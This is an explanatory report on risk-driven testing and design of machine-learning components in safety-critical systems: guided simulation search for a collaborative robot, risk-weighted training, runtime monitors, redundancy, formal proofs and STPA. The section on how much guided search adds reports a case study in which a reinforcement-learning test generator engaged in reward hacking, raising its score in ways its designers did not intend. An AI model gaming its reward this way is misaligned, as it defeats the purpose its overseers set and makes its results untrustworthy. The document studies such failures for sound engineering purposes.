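Step 3 is necessary because there are too many combinations to test. Five features with 20 values each give 3.2 million combinations, which would take about six years at one minute per run. A guided search saves time by using information from runs that did not fail. For example, if the hand stayed two centimetres outside the protective zone in one run and 80 centimetres outside in another, the algorithm makes small changes to the first run and makes little use of the second.

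A decision tree then splits the runs on one feature at a time, for example into those above and below some light level, until each group contains mostly violations or mostly safe runs. Each path through the tree is a rule that a person can read, which is more useful than a list of several hundred failed simulations. An engineer can turn such a rule directly into a requirement, for example that the arm must not run when the light on the belt is below 100 lux. The robot then needs a light sensor, and the sensor needs its own safety requirements.

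An engineer should check such a rule before relying on it. If the search happened to try dim light mostly together with a fast arm, the tree may attribute the effect of speed to light. The exact threshold also depends on which values the search tried, so it is worth running new simulations just above and just below it. The belt example needs the same care because it compares only two speeds, 0.1 and 0.5 metres per second, and the highest safe speed could be almost anywhere between them.

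After retraining the network, the team has to repeat the search on the new version before updating any likelihoods, because the earlier runs came from the old one.

### Testing the network alone and testing it in the loop

The simulations in this process are closed-loop tests, in which the network's outputs affect its later inputs. The papers usually call this "online testing", even when it happens entirely in a simulator. In an offline test, engineers give the network a fixed set of images and compare its answers with the correct ones.

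The two can disagree because the network's mistakes affect what happens next. If the network misses a hand, the arm keeps moving, and it may then block the camera's view of the hand and cause more misses. A fixed set of images can't reproduce this sequence, because the next image is the same whatever the network outputs. Testing on fixed images can also overstate the risk, since a miss may do no harm if the arm was moving away. Camilli and colleagues write that offline methods tend to give more optimistic results, citing a comparison on self-driving cars by Ul Haq and colleagues.

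However, closed-loop testing requires a lot of computation when the simulator is realistic. *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems*, a dissertation on driving systems, lists this among the main difficulties, along with a space of possible tests too large to explore fully. It also notes that outside suppliers often build the networks and don't give access to their internals. This lack of access is less of a problem for a guided search like the one on the robot, which needs only the simulator's settings and the measured outcome.

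Offline testing also has a problem of scale. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* describes testing on datasets that cover all potential real-world situations as infeasible, and proposes using measures of data quality to find where the component may be weak. Offline tests can use real photographs, whereas a closed-loop simulation has to generate its images. Engineers have good reason to do both offline and closed-loop testing, as the case of SMIRK's road worker showed.

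### Why violations found by a search are not a frequency

A guided search can prove that a system can fail under certain settings, but it doesn't show how often the system will encounter those settings. Engineers also need that frequency to update the likelihood of an event in a risk model.

*Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) applies Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk to robot cells. They define risk as a set of triplets ⟨*s*, *p*, *x*⟩, where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* its consequence. The search is good at finding *s*. The simulator can help with *x*, for example by recording the arm's speed, but neither the search nor the simulator supplies *p*.

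Camilli and colleagues propose estimating *p* from the search. As the search concentrates on dangerous values of each domain feature, the engineers note the interval in which most of those values lie. "Loosely, the larger the intervals the higher the likelihood of risks", they write. This doesn't always hold. Suppose violations occur when the light is between 0 and 300 lux on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and also when the arm moves at 1.8 to 2 metres per second on a scale from 0.5 to 2. The light interval covers 30% of its scale and the speed interval only 13%. But if the factory is always brightly lit and the arm usually runs at 1.9 metres per second, almost all the violations in use will come from speed.

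The correct calculation weights each condition by how common it is in use:

*P*(violation) = Σ *P*(condition in use) × *P*(violation | condition)

Suppose a search makes 400 runs and gives 300 of them a fast-moving operator because those runs looked promising. Of the 300 fast-operator runs, 180 end in a violation (60%), compared with two of the 100 runs with a slow operator (2%). The raw failure rate is 182 of 400, or 45.5%. If operators move fast in only 1% of real work cycles, the weighted rate is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.6%. Even this is probably too high, because the search also picked the worst light and the worst angles within each group.

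Importance sampling can fully correct for this by dividing each run's weight by the probability that the search would choose it. Camilli and colleagues mention the technique, but they use it to find important values, not to make this correction. The correction requires a search that can reach every kind of failure and whose choices have known probabilities. Those probabilities are generally not known for genetic algorithms. The correction also requires the distribution of conditions in real use, which must come from another source, such as the factory's light sensors and motion logs. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) identifies the same gap in simulation testing of ML systems generally, which has no established distribution of test cases and no agreed stopping point.

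An engineer can still use the search results without knowing a frequency, since a known way to hurt somebody is often worth removing however rare it is. But the engineer should not enter a likelihood taken from the search into the model as if it were a measurement from the factory floor.

### What the 2023 experiment found

In *Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis for ML-enabled Critical Systems*, Adigun, Huck and colleagues (2023) tested the search step on a simulated human–robot workcell. The robot used a "safety-rated monitored stop", which requires it to halt while a person is in the shared space. The search looked for scenarios that were dangerous on two measures, the smallest distance between the person and the arm and their relative speed. Including speed partly makes up for the original model's lack of severity, because faster impacts tend to do more damage.

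They compared four ways of choosing scenarios:

- Random search picks settings without using earlier results, and served as the baseline.
- A genetic algorithm keeps the most dangerous scenarios, combines their settings and makes random changes.
- An evolutionary strategy also keeps the best scenarios, but relies mainly on random changes to them.
- Simulated annealing changes one scenario step by step. Early on it sometimes accepts a less dangerous version, which helps it to avoid getting stuck.

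In the May 2024 talk *Risk-Driven Testing and Certification in Simulated Environments*, Felderer reported results from 20 runs of 400 simulated scenarios each, or 8,000 scenarios per configuration. All three guided algorithms found more failures than random search, and the genetic algorithm found the most. However, the failures from the evolutionary strategy and simulated annealing fell into more clusters, which suggests that these two algorithms found more kinds of failure.

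Adigun and colleagues warn that choosing a testing strategy only by the number of failures it finds may be misleading. Suppose one algorithm finds 300 failures that all happen because the arm swings fast while the operator reaches across, and another finds 150 failures from that cause and three others. A single repair could remove all 300, but the first algorithm's results would not help the team find the other three causes.

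To check that the clusters differed, the researchers used LIME, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an individual result. For every failure, they listed the features from most to least important. They measured the distance between two lists as the number of single-item changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the list's length. For example, "robot speed, human speed, robot wait, human wait" and "robot speed, human wait, robot wait, human speed" have a distance of 0.5 because they differ in two of four places. The median distance was about 0.25 for failures within a cluster and about 0.65 for failures in different clusters.

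That is decent evidence that the clusters reflect different combinations of features, but weaker evidence that they reflect different causes, because LIME's explanations are approximations and the number of clusters depends on the clustering method's settings. A stronger test would be to repair the cause of one cluster and see whether the failures in the others persist.

Across all failures, the robot's speed mattered most, followed by the human's speed and how long each of them waited. Three features describing diffuse light mattered least, and Felderer concludes that the perception component is fairly robust to changes in lighting. This seems to conflict with the earlier simulation, in which light below 100 lux made violations very likely. The two set-ups may differ. Both results could also be true of the same robot, because the average effect over the whole range of light levels can be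 small even if the darkest part of the range is very dangerous. Splitting light into three features also divides its importance between them. It would therefore be a mistake to drop lighting from the risk model because of its low rank.

### How much guided search adds

The advantage over random search may depend on how the simulated runs are classified. The experiment's replication package sorts them into failed runs, passed runs and false "positives", and how a team defines these categories can affect any comparison between algorithms.

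*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) tested driving systems by combining a search for many kinds of violation with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which changes to make to the road scene. It found significantly more violations than random search. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) repeated the comparison under the same settings but removed a confounding factor in how collisions were treated, and the advantage over random testing disappeared.

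The robot experiment used different algorithms, so the replication doesn't refute it. But the replication does mean that a result from one simulated workcell needs repeating before anyone bases a safety process on it, which the public package makes possible.

A search can also score well without finding anything useful. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a case study on a mobile robot, reports that the tests lacked diversity and that "reward hacking" occurred, where the learning program raises its score in ways its designers did not intend. For instance, if the score rewards a small distance and a high relative speed, a simulated operator would do very well by running into a stationary arm. The study tested only systematic errors in the robot's controller, such as bugs and design flaws, and left random effects such as measurement noise for later work. Those effects matter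 a lot when estimating risk.

### What has followed in robotics and aviation

Felderer has since extended the programme towards aircraft certification, and argues that risk-driven testing in simulation could make it cheaper to certify parts of safety-critical systems. At present, a manufacturer builds a prototype, puts it on a purpose-built rig and measures what happens when something fails. Authorities accept this method after decades of experience, but it is slow and expensive. Felderer proposes that engineers estimate risk in simulation while they are still designing the aircraft.

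The Virtual Product House, a project of the German Aerospace Center, has automated its simulations of design, manufacturing and testing, and checked them against real production and tests. But the simulation software, a chain of about ten specialised tools, has no codified, testable requirements. An expert judges whether the resulting wing model is plausible, and experts are not always consistent. Felderer lists the credibility of the whole process with authorities as an open research question, so risk-driven certification was still a plan in 2024.

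*Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025) responds to the complaint that practitioners see little value in risk assessments that are separate from the robot's implementation. It attaches the assessment to the behaviour tree, a diagram-like program that many developers already use to decide what a robot does next. Five practitioners evaluated the approach, which is enough to find obvious problems but not to show that it makes robots safer.

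The heuristics-based work on robot cells avoids the frequency problem by leaving probabilities out of its hazard indicators. It calculates a continuous measure of danger from quantities such as speed and distance, using the ranges that are acceptable under existing standards. This seems sensible for a robot that has to react within a fraction of a second, but a factory can't use the measure to estimate how many injuries to expect per year.

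*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) goes further in the same direction with a monitor that assigns a risk level to the current state of the robot and its operator, then selects a fixed response for that level. Its developers proved properties of this mapping in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. They demonstrated the monitor on seven states, from a robot working alone to an emergency, including cases of excessive speed and contact force. The proofs remove a class of programming mistakes, but the monitor still depends on correct inputs. If the camera misses a hand, the monitor can misjudge the state and select an unsuitable response even though the mapping is correct.

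### REAL and the option of changing the requirement

In the robot process, a failure usually leads to a change in the surroundings or the network. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the requirement was wrong. Its framework, REAL, treats failure as a "first-class construct", much as Camilli and colleagues treat risk. REAL uses failures to explore alternative requirements for the data, the model and the system.

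The framework builds on a standard formula in requirements engineering:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

If the assumptions about the world (*D*) hold and the system behaves as specified (*S*), the requirements (*R*) are satisfied. For an automatic brake, *R* might be that pedestrians can cross safely, *S* the behaviour of the detector and the brake, and *D* the assumption that pedestrians are visible. A failure is a case in which this implication does not hold. The team can respond by improving the system (*S*), stating the requirement more precisely (*R*), or writing down an unstated assumption (*D*).

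REAL describes scenarios with a grammar, a set of rules for combining an actor, an environment and a behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios from the grammar and runs them in a driving simulator. A failure is "valid" if it happens in conditions the system is supposed to handle, and "spurious" if it comes from an unrealistic or out-of-scope scenario. Engineers group the valid failures, turn each group into an obstacle to one of the goals, and decide what to change. Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim that this finds every failure. The search covers only scenarios the grammar can express, so it can't include a dog running into the road until someone adds dogs to the grammar.

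They demonstrated the process on a simulated car with a standard object detector. The original version consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brake. Fog made detection worse, and some combinations of clothing and background also caused problems. The team then tried several repairs:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger network | Accuracy score up from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking continued at short distances |
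| Fine-tune on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions with children down from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog up from 0% to 100% |
| Retrain on 50 labelled failures | Confidence up by less than 5%; failures with children and fog remained |
| Brake gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children down from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The larger network scored 17% better offline and still failed on the road, which shows why an offline score is not enough. Bennaceur and colleagues blame the late braking on the network's processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. That explanation is less convincing, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Unless the delay builds up elsewhere in the system, something else probably caused the late braking.

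Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may come from learning what simulated children look like. The original network was trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, and the extra examples came from the same simulator as the tests. The fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian.

Gentle braking changes the requirement as well as the software. The original requirement was to brake if there is a pedestrian. The new one specifies what the car must do when it is unsure, which became necessary only when the failures showed how often the detector was unsure about children. Bennaceur and colleagues do not report how often the car braked unnecessarily after this change. The increase could be substantial, since an earlier adjustment to the detector's thresholds had also increased unnecessary braking.

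Gentle braking alone, without any retraining, reduced collisions with children from 100% to 8%, and fine-tuning alone reduced them to 0% in normal weather. Bennaceur and colleagues, however, summarise the drop to 8% as the result of coordinated changes at several layers. The experiment shows that REAL can organise a set of repairs and connect each one to a goal, but not that a team needs changes at several layers or that a team using REAL does better than one without it. The researchers say they did not design the study to establish the last point.

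REAL also doesn't represent likelihood or severity. An obstacle either prevents a goal or doesn't, so a team with ten obstacles and time to fix three has to rank them in some other way. RiskML could be used to represent likelihood and severity, if the team has a sound source for the likelihoods.

Developers can abuse the option of changing requirements in response to failures. A company whose car fails in fog could declare fog out of scope, and the formula would hold again even though the car had not improved. That is legitimate if the car can recognise fog and refuse to drive in it. Otherwise, the car can still fail in fog, but the failure no longer counts. Bennaceur and colleagues treated 50% fog as a valid test and more extreme fog as out of scope, which seems reasonable. But they made that judgement themselves, because no stakeholders or practitioners took part in the evaluation.

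## Building risk into training, data and system design

Engineers can use a risk estimate while they are still training the network. Suppose the camera on the Bolzano robot places the operator's hand 20 centimetres further from the arm than it really is. The arm may keep moving when it should stop. If the camera places the hand the same distance too close, the arm stops early and the line loses a second or two. Training reduces a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, and standard loss functions score these two errors the same.

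*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry for a truck ahead of a car. Two predicted boxes can overlap the real truck equally well, but the one that places the truck's rear too far away is more likely to cause a crash. In the paper's simulations, a common accuracy score had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate, compared with 0.93 for a score that also penalised boxes for leaving the near side of an object uncovered.

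Training that rewards every correct answer equally may improve performance on easy cases but not on dangerous ones. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a driving model this way. Its correct answers to routine perception and prediction questions rose from 459 to 500, while those to safety-critical prediction questions fell from 542 to 530. The fall could be due to chance, but the training clearly did more for the routine questions.

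### Calculating the risk of an error

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to calculate the consequences of a perception error and use them in training. In the paper's set-up, a perception network estimates the true state *s* from an image, and a controller *g* chooses an action based on the estimate *ŝ*. The perception error is *ε* = *ŝ* − *s*.

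They leave the images out of the risk calculation and ask what would happen if the network made error *ε* in state *s*, whatever image caused it. The controller acts on *s* + *ε*, so the system moves to its next state *s*′ with probability

*T*(*s*′ | *s*, *g*(*s* + *ε*))

The network will make another error in the next state. Corso and colleagues draw that error from an error model, π(*ε* | *s*), which estimates how likely each error is in each state. Repeating this to the end of an episode gives a total cost *Z*(*s*, *ε*), such as how far a pendulum has tipped over. The cost is random because the later errors are random.

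One way to summarise a random cost is its average, but an average can hide rare disasters. Corso and colleagues use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure common in finance:

CVaR_α(*Z*) = E[*Z* | *Z* ≥ VaR_α(*Z*)]

VaR_α, the value at risk, is the lowest level that the cost stays at or below with probability α. For costs that vary continuously, CVaR_α is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes.

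Suppose the same error could lead to 100 equally likely outcomes. In 90 nothing happens, in eight the operator gets a bruise (harm score 1), and in two the operator gets a crushed finger (harm score 100). The average score is 2.08, but the average over the worst tenth is 20.8. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary average, and raising it towards 1 approaches the worst case.

The risk of making error *ε* in state *s* is then

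ρ(*s*, *ε*) = CVaR_α[*Z*(*s*, *ε*)]

A high α is a form of caution about the error model, which engineers may have to write before the network exists.

### Using the risk in the loss and in the data

The first use of ρ is in the loss function. Corso and colleagues add it to the standard loss *L*, with a weight λ:

*L*_R(*s*, *ŝ*) = *L*(*s*, *ŝ*) + λρ(*s*, *ŝ* − *s*)

The standard term pushes all errors towards zero, while the risk term pushes the remaining errors in the less dangerous direction. If all errors in a state are equally risky, the risk term has no effect there, however dangerous the state is.

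They tested this on a simulated pendulum. A network estimates the pendulum's tilt from camera images, and a controller uses the estimate to try to keep the pendulum upright. Suppose the pendulum tilts 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to one side. If the network estimates 0.4 radians, the controller still pushes the right way. If it estimates zero, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Both errors are 0.2 radians, but ρ is higher for the second.

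The other use is in choosing training data. Each state gets a weight equal to the risk of the worst possible error minus the risk of no error:

*w*(*s*) = max_ε ρ(*s*, *ε*) − ρ(*s*, 0)

The subtraction matters because better perception cannot reduce the risk in some dangerous states. If the pendulum is already falling too fast to save, the risk might be 10 with either perfect perception or the worst error, so the state has a weight of zero and the training set would not contain it. A state where good perception reduces the risk from 8 to 0 has a weight of 8, so it would appear eight times as often as one where good perception reduces the risk from 1 to 0.

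The table shows how many steps the pendulum stayed up on average, out of a maximum of 500 (25 seconds). Corso and colleagues tried five values of α.

| Test | Standard training | Best value of α | Range over the five values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk term in the loss, 10,000 noisy examples | 234 | 492 | 391 to 492 |
| Data chosen by risk, 50 examples | 152 | 500 | 273 to 500 |

Every value of α did better than standard training on average, but the best results slightly overstate the method's benefit, because a team would have to choose α before knowing the outcome. The results also varied a lot, with only five training runs per setting. For example, the standard network trained on 50 examples had a mean of 152 steps, with a standard error of 89.

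Corso and colleagues also found that too much caution did harm. Performance tended to fall when α was very high, probably because later failure is then treated as inevitable in every state, so training does not reward accuracy in any of them.

### The aircraft test

The larger test used a system that detects other aircraft with a camera and avoids them. A network checks each image for an intruding aircraft. If it detects one, the system obtains the intruder's position and speed by other means, and a controller commands the aircraft to climb, descend or carry on. Corso and colleagues trained the standard network on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, with intruders spread evenly over the field of view.

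The error here is failing to detect an intruder. This makes no difference when a collision is a second away, because it is too late to turn, and it matters little when the intruder is far off if there will be more chances to see it. The weight *w* is highest when there is just enough time to avoid a collision, so the training set chosen by risk concentrates on those moments.

They then simulated 1,000 encounters that would each end in a near-collision (within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally) if neither aircraft reacted. Compared with standard training, choosing training data by risk reduced near-collisions by 33%. The risk term in the loss alone gave only a slight improvement. Using both reduced near-collisions by 37%.

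On a separate set of evenly spread images, the standard network found 38% of intruders, and about 78% of its detections were correct. The network trained with both methods found 39%, and about 79% of its detections were correct. The risk-driven network was hardly more accurate overall, but it performed better at high-risk moments. A requirement on overall accuracy, such as SMIRK's 93%, could not have distinguished the two networks.

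The 37% applies to these encounters, a narrow selection in which the aircraft flew towards each other nearly head-on, in straight lines and at constant speed. Corso and colleagues also left false alarms out of the risk function, reasoning that they affect efficiency but not the risk of collision. That may be acceptable when a false alarm causes a small change of altitude, but not in a car, where it can cause ghost braking. Corso and colleagues say that their methods do not guarantee safety and that the resulting systems still need testing.

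### Relaxing the assumptions

The method requires a known controller, a simulator of how the system moves, and an error model. The calculation also covers a grid of all possible states, which is easy for a pendulum with two variables but not for a street full of traffic.

A less obvious assumption is that each error depends only on the current state. Misses tend to cluster, so the error model can understate the risk of a miss, although a higher α partly compensates. The same assumption rules out perception systems that combine information from many images over time, as Corso and colleagues acknowledge.

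Liao and colleagues use a loss function that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car and needs no controller model. In its stronger version, if the centre of a truck is 10 metres away, a point on the truck 8 metres away gets (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, times the weight of the centre. They added this loss to SparseDrive, a driving model that learns perception and planning together. The collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, but general detection accuracy also fell by about one point.

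This is much simpler than calculating ρ, but distance is only a rough guide to danger. A parked truck five metres to the side may matter less than a car 30 metres ahead that is braking hard. The test was also offline, comparing planned paths with recorded traffic. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) raises another problem with existing safety-weighted scores: they do not express an individual error as a physical quantity that an engineer can interpret.

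Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, deal with a learned controller. They copy the part of a driving model that plans the car's path and connect it to a small network that takes the true positions of road users instead of camera images. The copy lets them search, with little computation, for movements of another vehicle that would make the model crash. They then look for an escape path in each scene and discard the scene if there is none. Like the subtraction in *w*(*s*), this avoids using training data on situations where no action would help.

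The planning part of each model was trained to follow the escape paths in realistic video of 50 scenes made for that model. In closed-loop tests, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's fell from 37.5% to 19.2%. Fifty handwritten scenes reduced the rates only to 17.9% and 34.3%. When DiffusionDrive was trained on the scenes made for SparseDrive, its rate fell only to 30.8%, so training data that works well for one model may be much less useful for another. A team that replaces its model would probably have to repeat the search.

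The copy missed about half of DiffusionDrive's real collisions in a comparison on recorded traffic. Each scene contained only one dangerous vehicle and no pedestrians, and the closed-loop tests used a single simulator.

Seyam and colleagues also found that DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8%, and they conclude that planning was the main weakness. This seems to conflict with the gains that Liao and colleagues got from better perception in SparseDrive, but they could both be right because the two studies used different tests. Seyam and colleagues also counted a vehicle as detected if the model found it at least half the time, and a model could meet that standard and still place the vehicle a metre too far away.

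### Remove the hazard, add safeguards, inform users

Better training still leaves some errors, so engineers must also design the rest of the system to tolerate them. ISO 12100's order of preference also applies here, so engineers first remove the hazard if possible, then add safeguards, and rely on information for users only for the remaining risk.

The order reflects how many things have to go right for each measure to work. A robot arm that is too slow and light to injure anyone is safe even if the camera and software fail and the operator makes a mistake. A protective stop depends on a working sensor, controller and brake. A warning sign depends on a person reading, remembering and obeying it, even at the end of a long shift.

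Removing a hazard often means giving up some of the benefit. A slow robot arm sorts fewer objects, and an arm behind a fence can't learn from an operator beside it. Considering removal early is still worthwhile, because a team that has spent a year training a hand detector may be reluctant to move the belt so that nobody needs to reach over it.

In *Risk and Planning for Mistakes*, a lecture for software engineers, Kaestner advises them to assume that any prediction may be wrong and to put protection outside the model. One exercise concerns a smart toaster, with a camera and a learned model, that might catch fire. Its thermal fuse can cut the power if the toaster gets too hot, whatever the model predicts. Designers can also make actions easy to undo, which works for a smart light switch but not when the mistake causes a collision.

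Asking a person to confirm each decision is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Kaestner warns that people can develop notification fatigue and complacency, and start approving whatever the system suggests. If a hand detector is right 999 times out of 1,000, its supervisor gets very little practice at noticing an error.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a component while it runs and triggers a fallback, such as a stop, when something looks wrong. It may check whether an input resembles the training data, whether an output is physically possible, or whether the system is approaching a dangerous state.

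Stopping the robot reduces availability, the share of time in which the system does its job. Suppose a monitor on the robot checks ten images per second over an eight-hour shift, or 288,000 images, and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them. If each of the 288 unnecessary stops takes 20 seconds to clear, the line loses 96 minutes, a fifth of the shift. Factory staff may then be tempted to switch the monitor off.

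Requiring three alarms in a row would prevent many of these stops, but it would also delay necessary ones by 0.2 seconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 centimetres in that time, so the protective zone would have to be larger, which would cause more stops.

A monitor also needs information about what the system's next action would lead to. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) compared ways of ranking possible actions by risk in two simulated tasks, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Rankings based on the current state and the proposed action scored only 0.55 and 0.53. Rankings based on a prediction of what would happen next scored 0.79 in both tasks, which is much better but still far from reliable.

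How a system responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. When SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected an image as unfamiliar, the car carried on, so it would not brake if the detector wrongly rejected an image of a road worker. For the robot arm, the natural response to an unfamiliar image is to stop. But an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard.

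*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) proposes that a car keep a record of the last few moments. If the car loses its perception at speed, it can use the record to project the likely hazards forward and rank them by probability times impact. The car could instead assume that there are obstacles everywhere, but the paper calls this unrealistic when the road is empty. Using the record would help with a lorry that was already in view, but not with a motorcycle that arrives after the cameras fail.

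### Using uncertainty estimates

Many networks also output a confidence score, and the system can slow down or stop when the score is low. This helps only if the score falls when the network is wrong. Networks can give wrong answers very high scores, especially when they have learned an accidental cue.

Another approach is to bound a perception network's error and act on the worst case within that bound. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) calls such a bound a perception contract. The method picks the riskiest state consistent with the network's output and passes it to the controller. The paper proves that the system stays safe as long as the network's error stays within the bound.

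Suppose the robot's contract is that the measured distance to a hand is never wrong by more than 20 centimetres. If the camera reports one metre, the controller treats the hand as 80 centimetres away. The protective distance calculated earlier for a slow arm was 0.93 metres, so the arm has to stop at any reading below 1.13 metres. A contract that allows a larger error is easier to meet, but it makes the arm stop more often.

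The proof doesn't hold if the network breaks the contract, for example by failing to detect a hand. Unfamiliar inputs are the most likely cause of such failures. An earlier method was safe only while errors stayed within a fixed bound, so *ATOM-CBF* (2025) adapts the controller to unfamiliar inputs.

### Why redundant networks may fail together

Redundancy means giving the same job to two or more components, so that one can fail without causing harm. The effect depends on how their outputs are combined. The table assumes that each network misses 1% of hands and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of images, and that their errors are independent.

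| Rule | Hands missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two networks, stop if either sees a hand | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Two networks, stop only if both see a hand | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Three networks, majority decides | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

Stopping when either network detects a hand makes misses a hundred times rarer but doubles the false alarms, so the time lost would rise from 96 minutes to about three hours. Stopping on a majority vote of three networks appears to reduce both misses and false alarms compared with a single network, but it requires a third network and the computer to run it.

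The networks' errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Networks trained on the same images learn from the same gaps and labelling mistakes, and networks that use the same camera are affected by the same glare and blind spots. Kaestner makes the same point about voting among models trained on biased data. Suppose a tenth of each network's misses are hands in dark gloves, which every network misses. Then at least 0.1% of hands go undetected under any of these rules, ten times the figure in the second row, and adding a fourth or fifth network does not lower that minimum.

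The different models and training sets that Salay and colleagues recommended should reduce the overlap, but a different sensor is usually better. A light curtain, which stops the arm when something interrupts a row of beams, doesn't depend on the colour of a glove. It has other weaknesses, but they are less likely to coincide with the camera's. The only way to know is to measure how often the two components fail on the same cases, which a team can do with its existing test data.

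### What cheaper proofs add

Monitors, voting rules and brake controllers usually consist of conventional code, and a bug in them can remove the protection they provide. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to rule such bugs out. It used to require years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most projects.

AI has made formal software verification much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. While working on the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that, in a modelled computing environment, each of 239 test programs ends normally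 on inputs of up to 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

It doesn't matter much that an AI wrote the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so the AI has to try again.

The remaining difficulty is deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and that choosing these has become the bottleneck. For example, a brake controller that never crashes can still command the wrong speed. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about formal verification but notes that verified systems can still have bugs.

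For the robot, a team could now reasonably try to prove that the controller orders a stop within 50 milliseconds of any message reporting a hand, and that it orders a stop if the camera's messages cease. The team could not prove in the same way that the network reports every hand, because the team has no formal definition of a hand. In the earlier example, where the arm failed to stop in about 101 of every 100,000 approaches, eliminating every brake failure would prevent only one of those 101 failures.

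Proofs can still help with learned behaviour if they are conditional. A team might prove that the arm never touches the operator as long as the measured distance is within 20 centimetres of the true distance. The team then has to test how often that condition fails, which is a narrower question than whether the whole robot is safe.

### Reusing design knowledge

Much of this advice is the same from one system to the next. *Pattern-based AI Risk Assessment* (Ikhsan, Kiesling and colleagues, workshop paper, September 2025) proposes a library that links common designs to their usual risks. An engineer diagrams the system using standard parts, and each part comes with a list of general risks, consequences and remedies. The engineer then describes the application and the people it affects, and works out what each general risk would mean for them.

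One example is a language model that sorts terms into a hierarchy, where the general risk is that it makes things up. In a medical system, it might file the lunate, a wrist bone, under the forearm. A treatment system that relies on the hierarchy could then recommend the wrong procedure. In an online shop, the same kind of error puts a product in the wrong category and loses the shop some sales.

A similar entry for robots might link "camera network triggers protective stop" to clustered misses and suggest a second sensor of a different type. Engineers would then learn of the risk while the design is still easy to change, without having to rediscover it themselves.

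Ikhsan and colleagues illustrated their method with one risk in two applications and did not measure whether it saves time or finds risks that engineers would otherwise miss. A library also works best for risks that belong to a single component. Kaestner notes the same limit in failure mode and effects analysis, a long-established method in which engineers consider how each component of a system could fail. Either approach could easily miss a case like the faster belt in Bolzano, where no component failed.

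## Analysing hazards as failures of control in the whole system

The faster belt in Bolzano made the robot dangerous although every part worked. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin this way, with unsafe interactions and poor control among components that each work as designed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as her central claim.

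A well-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the lander unfolded its legs, their sensors gave off a brief signal, which was normal. This signal was missing from the software's requirements, so the software probably treated it as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. No part had broken, but nothing in the design ensured that the engines would keep running until the lander was down.

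Leveson recommends asking which constraints a system must enforce and how it could fail to enforce them, without first estimating how likely each failure is. A factory may have good records of how often brakes wear out, but it has none for a design mistake in new software or a manager's decision to speed up a conveyor belt. An analyst who must give every hazard a probability will either invent figures for these or leave them out. This is a good reason not to start with probabilities, but a weaker reason to avoid them altogether, since records do exist for some failures, such as brake wear.

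### STPA, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method that Leveson built on this view. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, describe five steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system won't accept, so it can be an injury or a failed mission.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. It shows the commands that go down and the feedback that comes back up.
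3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in some context.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act that way.
5. Derive requirements that would prevent it.

For the sorting robot, the loss is an injury to the operator, and a suitable hazard is "the arm moves while a person is within the protective distance". "The arm is moving" can't be the hazard, because an STPA hazard must be a state that the system never needs to be in, and the arm has to move to sort anything.

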